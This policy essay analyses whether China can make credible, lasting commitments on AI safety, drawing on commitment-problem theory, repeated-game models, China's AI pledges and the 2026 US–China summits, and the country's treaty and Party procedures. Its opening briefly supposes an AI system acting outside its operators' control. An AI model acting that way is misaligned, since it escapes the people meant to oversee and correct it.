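# Can China make lasting commitments on AI safety? Who can bind the country, and what survives a change of leader

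## What makes a government's promise credible?

In negotiations between governments, AI safety means preventing serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. A system might help someone build a weapon or break into a power grid, or it might act outside the control of the people who run it. The United States and China develop most of the world's leading systems. If only one of them observes a limit, much of the danger remains and the other may gain an advantage, so proposals for international rules tend to raise the questions of what China would agree to and whether it would keep the agreement.

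In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a US–China AI dialogue, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing the AI Dialogue, and to an AI incident channel, a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. In November, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the planned exchanges would cover testing advanced models before release, preserving human control, and reporting incidents. These are modest undertakings. A promise to forgo a powerful system, or to let foreigners check a data centre, would require far more sacrifice and trust.

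### The commitment problem

A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to expect the promiser to keep even when breaking it becomes tempting. A commitment problem arises when two sides both prefer a deal to no deal, but the deal fails because at least one side cannot assure the other that it will keep the deal later.

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) is a standard treatment of this idea in the study of war. Fearon asks why rational states fight when war harms both sides and some settlement should leave both better off. Part of his answer is that no authority stands above states to enforce a settlement, and in some situations at least one of them would gain by breaking it. He pictures two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who both prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the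 other alone. Repeated meetings don't help, because the victim of the first betrayal would be dead and unable to retaliate.

Gradual shifts in power cause a similar problem. A rising state may want to promise not to press its advantage once it is strong, since the promise could spare it an attack while it is still weak. But it cannot bind its future self. In Fearon's model, the declining state may then attack early because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. His example is Russia before 1914, whose leaders might have wished to promise Austria restraint in the Balkans. Everyone could see that nothing would hold a stronger Russia to that promise, so it was not worth making.

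*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this reasoning to AI. It argues that commitment problems add to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. How well the analogy fits depends on whether a lead in AI could ever be as final as a shot in the back, which nobody has settled. If a lead would be partial or temporary, the injured side could still retaliate, and that threat could help deter cheating.

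A promise can lack credibility even when it is made in good faith. In Fearon's commitment problems, the two sides understand each other's motives perfectly but can't rely on a deal because of what each could gain later by breaking it. Whether leaders mean what they say about AI is therefore only part of what an outsider needs to judge, for China and the United States alike.

Rulers face a version of this problem at home, too. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson 2008) treats a leader's temptation to deny costly debts to past supporters as a central problem of politics. A leader whom nobody can block can make a promise quickly and drop it just as quickly. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) recounts a remedy that the economist Thomas Schelling proposed in the 1950s. A state can tie its own hands, so that going back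 on its word becomes impossible or far too damaging. Schelling was thinking of American threats to fight for distant interests, but the same logic applies to promises of restraint.

### Four questions to ask of a promise

A government weighing another government's promise needs to know whether that government has the authority to make the promise, whether it can carry it out, whether it will still want to later, and whether others can tell if it does.

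For a government's promise to be credible, its negotiator needs the authority to settle the matter or the backing of whoever has that authority. Without either, a foreign ministry may sign a text on military AI that the armed forces never accepted.

*Can it deliver?* Trump and Xi had the authority to agree on an incident channel in September, but someone then had to set it up, staff it and decide what counts as an incident. Two months later, VOA noted that Bessent's remarks still did not make clear whether it was working. When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called concrete action on the two leaders' existing understandings the key to keeping up momentum, according to the state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Washington has problems delivering too. After the Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November,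 Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research said in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that Trump had less room to deliver whatever he had promised.

A promise's credibility depends partly on whether the government will still want to keep it, and both interests and leaders change. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Taken literally, that assurance lasts only until one of them leaves office, and Trump's term ends in January 2029.

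A promise is more credible when others can check that it is being kept. Traders can see a tariff cut at customs, but a company that trains a forbidden model in an existing data centre may leave few outward signs. Checking compliance, known as verification, matters even when a government is honest, because without it others would struggle to tell that government from one that cheats.

A promise can pass some of these tests and fail others. In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, a statement Global Times also carried. He has ample authority, but he named no system, test or inspector, so outsiders have little to check.

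### Four forms a promise can take

A political commitment is a public promise between governments that is not legally binding, such as a joint statement or a summit understanding. The September agreement on the incident channel is an example. Leaders can make such promises quickly and abandon them without breaking any law. They may still face an audience cost, which is the political damage at home or abroad from breaking a public promise.

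A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding in international law, whatever its title. If one side breaks it, the other has a legal grievance and accepted grounds to suspend its own obligations. But no court can force a great power to dismantle a data centre, and many treaties let a party withdraw after giving notice. Legal form therefore does not determine credibility, because a political understanding that suits both sides can outlast a treaty that no longer suits one of them.

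Domestic law binds the people who build AI, which an agreement between governments usually does not do by itself. Its regulators, licences and penalties help a government carry out what it promised. But a foreign government cannot enforce it, and the state that passed the law can change it.

Company pledges come from the firms that hold the models and know most about them. A firm can promise to test its own systems, but it can't promise that its government won't build something similar or that it will resist an order from that government. A serious agreement would probably combine several of these forms, with a text agreed between states and domestic rules that make companies follow it.

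### The Chinese party-state

China is a party-state, meaning that bodies of the Chinese Communist Party direct state bodies at every level. The Party's top post is General Secretary, which Xi Jinping has held since 2012. Its highest collective decision-making body is the Politburo Standing Committee, which had seven members in 2026, including Xi. Below it, Party commissions set policy across ministries in fields such as foreign affairs and cyberspace, and a top leader usually chairs each one. A Party Congress meets every five years to renew the leadership, and the next is due in 2027.

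The premier heads the State Council, China's cabinet, which runs the ministries that draft and enforce most regulation. The legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), meets in full once a year. Between sessions, its permanent body, the NPC Standing Committee, passes laws and decides whether to ratify or abrogate major treaties. The Central Military Commission commands the armed forces, which answer to the Party. Xi Jinping chairs that commission, leads the Party and is state president. The Party makes the political decision on a treaty, and state bodies carry out the formal procedure.

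### When keeping a promise pays

Political scientists often study temptation with a repeated game, in which two governments meet period after period (a year, say) and each can cooperate or cheat. Four quantities matter for a government thinking of cheating:

- g is the one-time gain from breaking the promise. For an AI agreement, it might be the lead from secretly training a system that the agreement forbids.
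- b is the benefit of cooperation in each period, compared with having no agreement. It might come from the other side's restraint, or from early warning of accidents.
- δ, the discount factor, is the weight on the next period. At δ = 0.9, a benefit next year counts for 90% of the same benefit today.
- p is the chance that the other side detects a breach and ends cooperation for good.

If cooperation ends, the cheat loses b in every later period. The present value of that loss is δb + δ²b + δ³b and so on without end, which adds up to δb/(1−δ). The loss comes only with probability p. A government that cares about nothing else keeps its promise if

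g ≤ pδb/(1−δ).

The same condition deters a government that plans to cheat every period until someone catches it.

McGillivray and Smith (2000), in *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments*, cover the case where detection is certain. Cooperation requires δ to be at least (T−R)/(T−P), where T is the payoff from exploiting a partner, R the payoff when both cooperate and P the payoff when neither does. Putting g = T−R, b = R−P and p = 1 into the formula above gives the same result. They also note that ending cooperation forever is the harshest penalty available in this game. If it fails to deter two unified states, no milder retaliation will succeed.

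Suppose g = 5, b = 1, δ = 0.9 and p = 0.8. These values are illustrative, not estimates for China or AI. The right side is then 0.8 × 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 7.2, which exceeds 5, so the promise holds.

Suppose the decision belongs to a leader who counts only his own time in office and has a 90% chance of keeping power each period. Next year's benefit matters to him only if he is still in office, so his δ is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The right side drops to about 3.4 and the promise fails, though the country's interests have not changed. He would need roughly a 96% chance of keeping power each period for the promise to hold. With a 99% chance, the right side is about 6.5 and the promise holds. A secure autocrat can therefore be a fairly reliable partner while he is in office, but his successor will make his own calculation.

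Poor detection also weakens a promise. With δ back at 0.9 and p at 0.5, the right side is 4.5 and the promise fails again. So even a patient state that values the agreement may cheat if it has an even chance of getting away with it.

Temptation can also rise suddenly. In this example, a single period in which g rises to 8 is enough to break a promise that held comfortably at 5. That seems a real worry for AI, where a technical advance could quickly make a forbidden system much more valuable. The formula doesn't help with the gunslingers, because a betrayal that removes the other side leaves no one to retaliate.

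The credibility of a promise depends heavily on whether the player is a country or a person. McGillivray and Smith study what happens when foreign governments punish only the leader who cheated and resume cooperation with the next one. Citizens then have a reason to remove a leader who cheats, and a leader they can easily remove risks losing his job as well as the agreement. With T = 4, R = 3 and P = 2, cooperation between two unified states requires a δ of at least 0.5. If office itself is worth 3 a period to a removable leader, 0.25 is enough. A leader who is hard to remove doesn't face this extra pressure. Their model assumes that one person is solely responsible for policy, which is a strong assumption even for Xi's China, and accounts of Chinese behaviour differ over how far to treat the leader, the state or its institutions as the player.

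A promise's credibility depends on how quickly cheating would be detected, as well as how likely detection is. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) models monitoring as the length of time a state can cheat before the other side notices and responds. For AI, this delay may be a more useful measure than the odds of detection, because if inspectors arrive after a training run has finished, the state already has the gain from it. The model also implies that lopsided deals between equally powerful states are harder to enforce, because the side with the worse terms has more reason to renege.

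When governments expect to deal with each other for a long time, an agreement is easier to enforce, but its terms also matter more. In Fearon's model, both sides therefore hold out longer for a better deal. Talks on a lasting AI agreement could drag on because both governments expect it to last. Quick agreement does not prove that governments are serious, because those that expect no deal to be enforceable lose nothing by accepting terms they do not intend to keep.

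## What has China promised on AI safety so far?

By late November 2026, China had made public promises on AI safety, some alone and some with other governments. Its promises about dangerous AI are mostly too general for an outsider to check. The promises that name a date or a concrete step are mostly to hold talks.

### Principles and pledges, 2023 to 2025

In October 2023 Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of proposals in which Beijing called for AI to remain under human control at all times and for tests that match a system's risk. Beijing also objected to technological monopolies and to coercive measures that hold back other countries' AI, obviously targeting American limits on chip sales.

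Two weeks later, at a summit in Britain, China joined the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union in the Bletchley Declaration. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, represented China. The governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They resolved to identify shared risks, study them together and develop policies to manage them, but accepted that approaches might differ with "national circumstances", so two countries could follow quite different policies and both claim to comply. The declaration is a political commitment with no test, deadline or duty to restrict any system.

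Xi made a narrower promise with Joe Biden in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's written summary, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's written summary included the same point. China's agreement was not assured, since two months earlier it had declined to endorse a blueprint for military AI that about 60 countries, including the United States, supported at a conference in Seoul.

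The Lima statement still allows a machine to detect incoming missiles, rank the possible responses and advise the person who decides. Outsiders can't inspect a nuclear command system to see how much that person relies on the machine. The promise may hold anyway, because few leaders would want to give a machine the power to start a nuclear war, so the gain from cheating in the repeated game is small.

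In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, became the first to sign safety commitments published by the AI Industry Alliance of China, an industry body with government backing. They promised to set up safety teams, test models for dangerous behaviour before release, protect their data and infrastructure, disclose more about their models, and support safety research.

The Chinese pledge has no rule requiring a company to withhold a dangerous model, so a company could test a model, find a serious danger and still release the model without breaking the pledge. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, had already joined an international pledge that does include such a rule, in Seoul in May 2024. Companies that joined it agreed to set their own limits on acceptable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those limits.

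In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Its 13 points include risk assessment, safety testing and sharing information about threats, as well as computing infrastructure and help for poorer countries. China addressed the plan to all governments as a proposal for joint action. It sets China no specific task, so Beijing can hardly break it. Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization as a forum for cooperation, but did not propose giving it inspectors.

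Xi himself spoke in Shanghai in July 2026. A speech by the General Secretary can show Chinese officials what to take seriously, but it creates no legal duty to another country, and no outside body can rule on whether he has honoured it. Asia Times (2026) reported that China also formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the developing world, at that month's World AI Conference.

### Beijing, May 2026

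During Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May, he and Xi had "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue, according to Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun (South China Morning Post, 2026). Some news aggregators called the outcome an AI "safety pact", which is much more than this official account describes. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May presented the visit as a set of deals for American workers, farmers and industry, and opened with a pledge to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals.

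The agreement to talk still had some value because, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing pointed out, the two governments had held no official AI dialogue since May 2024 (Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). But the agreement set no limits on any AI system, so "pact" is the wrong word for it.

The two governments kept this promise within about four months. In early September, Chen reported plans for the first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump's return to office (*US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, 2026). On 24 September, China's commerce ministry confirmed that the first session had taken place in the United States during the eighth round of trade consultations (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, Global Times, 2026).

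The ministry said the session was part of the trade consultation mechanism. That gave AI a place in a process both governments already used, but it also tied AI talks to a trade relationship that could worsen. The Straits Times reports that the two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

### Washington, September 2026

When Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, each government published its own list of outcomes. The Chinese list is in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) and Arab News' *US, China to set up ‘communication channel’ for AI incidents* quote the American list.

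| Point | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | Exchange views on "risks and benefits" | Exchange views on "risks and benefits" |
| Next session | By November | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | "Bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "Bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
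| Terminology | The leaders agreed to say SI instead of AI | No such item |

The two versions agree on what the governments would do and differ mainly over the name. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the term super intelligence (SI). China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The Trump administration uses SI for AI in general, so the two names probably refer to the same technology. More importantly, Washington announced an agreement on terminology that Beijing left out of its own list.

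Foreign Minister Wang Yi also said the leaders had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" (Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026)). None of the eight points on China's written list contains this pledge, which sounds more ambitious than an exchange of views. Only wording that appears in both governments' lists is safe to treat as a shared commitment.

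That wording gives little detail. As Berkowitz noted, it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. Two months later, the public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

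The militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", but the Chinese text does not connect it to the AI incident channel.

Neither leader described the September agreement as a limit on AI development. Arab News reported that before the summit Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and claimed that China felt the same. At the White House, Xi called for AI development to remain under human control but did not say what that would require of a developer.

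### Shenzhen, November 2026

The leaders' third meeting of the year, on 19 November, produced less in writing. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), records one new agreement, to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. It presents the line about keeping AI under human control as Xi's own view, and the line repeats, almost word for word, a phrase from his October 2023 initiative. Washington had not published its own account when The Straits Times ran Bloomberg's report on the summit, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

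BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) described a larger result. The Chinese account contains no guardrails. The closest support came from Trump, who told reporters at the White House the day after the summit that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails" (Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*). The report of his remarks gives no rule, test or deadline. Euronews' headline on the day of the summit was *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The claim of "minimum guardrails" therefore rests on loose descriptions of the talks, with no published rule to support it.

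Bessent made the most substantial claim, telling CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that the technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview, he described an agreement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Straits Times reported the remarks in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

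These are different promises. Read literally, Bessent's first version would cover a drone's choice of a single target, while his last would let a general order an offensive and leave every later choice of target to machines. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word Biden and Xi used for nuclear weapons in 2024, because a tired officer who approves a machine's recommendations every few seconds is involved but may not be in control.

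Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, similarly warned in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure. He also said the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. A serious promise of human involvement might therefore require it to give up some of that speed, which makes the exact wording more important.

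Bessent sat beside Trump at the start of the meeting, so his account deserves some weight. But VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Without a Chinese text, other governments can't quote Beijing's words to it if its forces act differently. The Lima statement was much narrower, but it is stronger in this respect because both governments published it.

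It is unclear whether the dialogue session planned for November took place. EconoTimes reported that it was still due on 17 November. Neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting two days later nor Bloomberg's report mentions a session. By contrast, China's commerce ministry announced that the new US–China Board of Trade had held its first meeting, by video, on 13 November.

The governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as part of the dialogue. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). There is no public sign yet that the two sides have exchanged the testing methods he expected them to share.

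### How strong are these promises?

*The Concept of Legalization* (2000), a study of international agreements by Abbott, Keohane, Moravcsik and colleagues, offers three measures for comparing promises of such different kinds. Obligation is how far a promise legally binds the party that makes it. Precision is how clearly it defines what that party must or must not do. Delegation is how much power the parties give to someone else, such as a court or an inspectorate, to interpret the rules or settle disputes. An agreement can score high on one measure and low on another.

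| Promise | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Could an outsider spot a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Low: political declaration | Low | None | No |
| Biden–Xi nuclear statement, 2024 | Low: political statement in both governments' summaries | Medium: one decision, but "control" is undefined | None | Hardly: nuclear command is secret |
| Industry Alliance pledge, 2024 | Low: voluntary, companies only | Low to medium | None | In part: a company that disclosed nothing would stand out |
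| Global AI Governance Action Plan, 2025 | None: a proposal to all countries | Low | None | No |
| Agreement to hold AI talks, May 2026 | Low: political commitment | Medium: a clear act, but no date | None | Only after a long delay (first session in September) |
| Next dialogue session, agreed September 2026 | Low: political commitment | High on timing, low on content | None | Yes, if the governments say whether they met |
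| AI incident channel, agreed September 2026 | Low: political commitment | Low: no deadline or definition of an incident | None | Not reliably |
| Xi on human control of AI, November 2026 | None: his own statement | Low | None | No |
| Human involvement in military decisions, November 2026 | Unclear: only Bessent's account | Low: he gave several versions | None | No |

The vagueness of these promises is a bigger problem than their weak legal force. Suppose a Chinese company released a model that could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. A foreign government could complain that Beijing had ignored the spirit of the Bletchley Declaration, but it could not identify a specific commitment that China had broken. A promise to notify Washington 30 days before training any model above a stated size would be much easier to check, although outsiders would still need a way to detect the training.

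The November session is the clearest test on the list, but it has limits. If no session took place, the two governments missed their own deadline, though an outsider might not learn which one was responsible. If it did take place, that would show that China attends talks on AI safety, but not whether it restrains its developers.

The incident channel could affect safety directly, because an early warning might stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. But outsiders will rarely see the messages, and until the two sides define what they must report, a government can stay silent without obviously breaking its word.

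No third party has the authority to settle disputes, so each government judges its own conduct. For example, nobody could rule on a disagreement between Beijing and Washington over whether a failure was too minor to report.

### Two readings of Beijing's motives

A sceptic would say that China makes these promises for reasons that have little to do with safety, such as status. Talks between the two leading AI powers present China as America's equal, and its offers to poorer countries present it as their champion. Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators attributed Washington's interest in the September talks to fear that Beijing was gaining the upper hand in AI.

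Beijing also promotes norms that serve its interests. Its 2023 initiative called for human control of AI but also objected to measures that restrict other countries' AI, so a government that endorsed the whole text would have supported China's case against American chip controls. Those controls also give Xi a reason to keep Trump friendly, and speaking warmly about AI safety is an easy way to help do that. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that China needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls".

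On this reading, Fearon's model implies that the speed of the 2026 agreements is not a sign of seriousness. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told Bloomberg that such diplomacy, even at the friendliest of the year's summits, was unlikely to bring substantive change.

Optimists can point out that the leaders agreed in May to talk, and that by late September their officials had talked and the two governments had agreed on an incident channel. Xiao argues that the two countries can cooperate in practical ways while competing, so they need not trust each other first. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that he saw the September summit's emphasis on working-level contacts as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)).

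Xi has repeated the same phrase since 2023. It may be a slogan that requires nothing of him, or it may reflect a settled view that a party which insists on controlling everything else should also control AI. The promise would still have some value even if it were self-interested.

So far the evidence fits the sceptical reading a little better, because China has not publicly accepted a specific limit on its AI systems in any of these agreements. The incident channel could change that assessment. To use it honestly after a serious failure, China would have to tell the United States, its main rival, that a Chinese system had gone wrong, perhaps before anyone else knew. Such an admission would embarrass either government and might reveal a weakness, so a prompt warning from either would be better evidence of good faith than another statement about human control.

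## Who has the authority to bind China?

None of the AI promises China made between 2023 and 2026 was a treaty, so none needed a vote in its legislature. A binding limit on AI systems would probably need such a vote. Formally, three state bodies share the power to make treaties. In practice, Party leaders decide first, and the armed forces take orders through a chain of command that bypasses the cabinet.

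### The legal chain

Three articles of China's constitution divide the power to make treaties, and the NUS Centre for International Law's *Compilation of Constitutional and Legislative Provisions on Treaty Practice* (2012) gives their wording in English. Under Article 89, the State Council concludes treaties, which includes negotiating and signing them. Under Article 67, the NPC Standing Committee decides whether to ratify or abrogate "treaties and important agreements". Ratification is the formal act by which a state accepts that a signed treaty binds it. Under Article 81, the president ratifies treaties only as the Standing Committee has decided, so Xi can't ratify one on his own authority as president.

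The NPC Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国缔结条约程序法* (1990), China's law on treaty procedure, lists the agreements that need ratification:

- political treaties, such as treaties of peace or friendship
- treaties on territory and borders
- treaties on extradition and judicial assistance
- agreements that conflict with existing Chinese law
- agreements whose parties have decided that they need ratification
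- any others that need it

An AI treaty might go to the Standing Committee for a ratification vote because it counts as political or conflicts with an existing law. Foreign negotiators who don't want to rely on either can ask for a clause that requires ratification, which sends the treaty to the Committee whatever its subject.

Lesser agreements follow shorter procedures. The AI examples below are hypothetical.

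| Procedure | Who decides | Who signs the final instrument | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratification | NPC Standing Committee | President, with the foreign minister | A treaty limiting the training of powerful models |
| Approval | State Council | Premier or foreign minister | A binding agreement on reporting AI incidents |
| Filing or registration | State Council, or a ministry acting within its own remit | Nobody: signing the agreement is enough | A deal between two ministries to exchange testing methods |

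Under the 1990 law, the State Council decides whether to negotiate and sign a treaty, and the NPC Standing Committee receives the text only after it is signed, though an overview by the Organization for the Study of Treaty Law describes the State Council as negotiating under the direction of the NPC or its Standing Committee.

The State Council's treaty regulations, in force since 1 January 2023, require officials to report treaties that involve vital national interests, including security, to the Party's Central Committee before China concludes them, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022). The regulations also list ten types of treaty that need ratification, compared with six in the 1990 law. Local governments have no treaty power without special authorisation, as China Justice Observer's *China Promulgates Regulations for Conclusion of International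 Treaties* (2022) noted, so Shanghai can host an AI conference but would need that authorisation to sign an AI treaty.

Outsiders can read these rules but know little about how officials wrote them. Chang (2024), in *The Core of Observing the Conclusion of Treaties and Agreements*, writes that the government published a different draft for comment in 2017. Nothing further followed until Premier Li Keqiang issued the present regulations in October 2022, and the public never learned how the draft had become the final text.

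A ratified treaty still has to take effect within Chinese law, and the constitution does not specify how treaties rank against ordinary statutes. Zhao (2010), in *国际条约在中国法律体系中的地位*, argued that treaties rank above statutes and below the constitution, but conceded that the question remained unsettled. The Foreign Relations Law of 2023 settled part of it by providing that treaties must not contravene the constitution. It was the first Chinese statute to address the relationship between treaties and the constitution, according to the Constitution Office's *关于对外关系法草案合宪性涉宪性问题的研究意见* (2024), a legal opinion written for the legislature.

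The same law commits China to carry out its treaties in good faith, but under Article 31 doing so must not harm sovereignty, security or the public interest. A Chinese official who wanted to keep inspectors out of a data centre could cite that article at home, but it would be a poor defence abroad, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which China joined in 1997, bars states from using domestic law to justify breaking a treaty.

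### How China would leave a treaty

Article 19 of the 1990 law requires withdrawal from a treaty to follow the procedure for concluding one. For a ratified treaty, the foreign ministry would put a proposal to the State Council, which would send it to the NPC Standing Committee for a decision. The president would act on that decision, and the foreign ministry would notify the other parties. So under Chinese law Xi can't take the country out of a ratified treaty just by announcing it. American presidents have had more freedom. George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without asking the Senate.

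International law does little to stop a state from leaving a treaty. Bu writes in *论国际条约的单方退出* that the restraints are mostly procedural, such as notice periods and a duty to give reasons, and urges China to spell out its domestic exit procedure in more detail. Much therefore depends on the treaty's own exit clause. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, and in an AI treaty that period might end before a large training run had finished.

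### The Party's chain

The constitution gives the Party's General Secretary no treaty power, but he has authority over treaties because the Party directs the people who hold that power. Article 5 of the NPC Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国对外关系法* (Foreign Relations Law, 2023) puts all of China's foreign work under the Party's centralised and unified leadership. A draft revision of the State Council's organic law, *中华人民共和国国务院组织法(修订草案)* (NPC Observer, 2023), required the State Council, the cabinet that signs treaties, to carry out the Party centre's decisions. The NPC made this requirement law in March 2024.

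At the top, the Politburo Standing Committee formally decides by majority, but the General Secretary, Xi Jinping, calls the meetings and sets the agenda. The committee's discussions are secret, so outsiders can't tell how often anyone disagrees with Xi or gets him to change his mind.

Four Party commissions would have an interest in a limit on AI:

- The Central Foreign Affairs Commission sets diplomatic strategy. Xi chairs it, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi runs its office.
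- The Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi also chairs, directs internet and data policy. Its office doubles as the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main regulator of public chatbots.
- The Central Science and Technology Commission, which the Party created in 2023, directs research policy. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang heads it.
- The Central National Security Commission, again under Xi, deals with threats to the state and to Party rule. In May 2023 it called for better security governance of AI.

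These commissions don't sign treaties. Article 9 of the Foreign Relations Law makes a central foreign affairs body responsible for making and coordinating policy, which in practice means the first of the four. No public rule determines which commission would lead on a treaty about computing power. Science officials might worry that the treaty would slow research, while security officials might think it would protect the country. The Politburo Standing Committee or Xi would have to settle a serious disagreement.

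Lower officials have little room to improvise because a Party regulation requires them to seek instructions from above on major matters. The regulation reaches widely enough that the Fujian Medical Products Administration's *理论学习参考* (2024), a study packet for the staff of a provincial drug regulator, includes it. A Chinese diplomat who hears a new proposal in an AI dialogue will therefore usually have to take it back to Beijing before answering.

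### The separate line to the armed forces

The Central Military Commission commands China's armed forces; the premier does not. The commission exists as both a Party body and a state body with the same members. The defence ministry mainly handles contact with foreign militaries.

Article 93 of the constitution makes the chairman of the Central Military Commission responsible for its work. The Party wrote the "chairman responsibility system" into its charter in 2017. Under this system, the chairman has the final say on all major military questions, and the other members advise him and carry out his decisions. Xi Jinping has been chairman since 2012, and investigations of senior officers have since left several of the commission's other seats vacant.

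A promise about military AI would have to pass down this chain of command. If Xi did agree in Shenzhen that humans should take part in military decisions, as Bessent claimed, the agreement would have little effect until the commission turned it into orders, training and rules for weapons design. Civilian regulators could apply a limit on computing power to Alibaba, but they have no authority over a data centre that the armed forces run. Foreign negotiators would need both a text that explicitly covers military computing and some sign that the commission had accepted it.

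Xi has authority over both the civilian ministries and the military. The premier has no seat on the Central Military Commission, and the generals on it have no authority over the ministries.

### From a summit to a joint statement

A joint statement involves almost no law, and the NPC Standing Committee has no part in it. Officials from both countries negotiate the wording. On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry would normally lead and clear any passage on technology or weapons with the bodies responsible. Xi then approves the text, perhaps after a commission or the Politburo Standing Committee has discussed it. The leaders meet, and the governments publish either one text or, as in September 2026, two separate lists.

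Chinese officials treat what the leaders agree as an instruction. After the Shenzhen meeting, Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that working teams should communicate more to put the two presidents' earlier understandings into practice. Xi told Trump that the guiding role of head-of-state diplomacy was "irreplaceable", CNA reported. William Yang of the International Crisis Group read that remark as a message to Washington's foreign policy circles, but it is also a fair description of how Beijing works, because a summit gives officials permission to cooperate on subjects they might otherwise avoid.

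Leaders can use this route for very serious matters. On 19 November in Shenzhen, Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026). Chinese officials could evidently agree on a written text with Washington that day, so a shortage of time is a less likely explanation for the lack of a text on AI in military decisions. But the nuclear statement was much easier to agree on, because China had already endorsed it in January 2022 with the other four permanent members of the UN Security Council.

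### A treaty capping training compute

Suppose China and the United States agreed to cap training compute, the total computation a developer uses to train one model. The Chinese procedure would run roughly as follows.

1. The foreign ministry and the other ministries concerned draft a Chinese text and recommend talks to the State Council. Because the subject touches national security, officials also report to the Party's Central Committee. In practice Xi and the Politburo Standing Committee would decide whether to go ahead.
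2. The premier or foreign minister signs the negotiators' credentials. If the talks change the Chinese draft in a major way, it goes back to the State Council.
3. Ministry lawyers check the text against Chinese law and existing treaties, and consult the justice ministry about any conflict. China's representative then signs.
4. The foreign ministry sends the signed treaty to the State Council, which refers it to the NPC Standing Committee. The Council of Chairpersons, the inner leadership that convenes the committee's sessions and proposes their agendas (as NPC Observer's *NPCSC Session Watch* (2026) recorded in August), puts it on the programme, and the members vote.
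5. Xi signs the instrument of ratification as president, and the foreign minister countersigns it. The two governments exchange instruments. The Standing Committee publishes the treaty in its bulletin, and the foreign ministry registers it with the United Nations.

China can also stop halfway. It signed the nuclear test-ban treaty in 1996 and has never ratified it.

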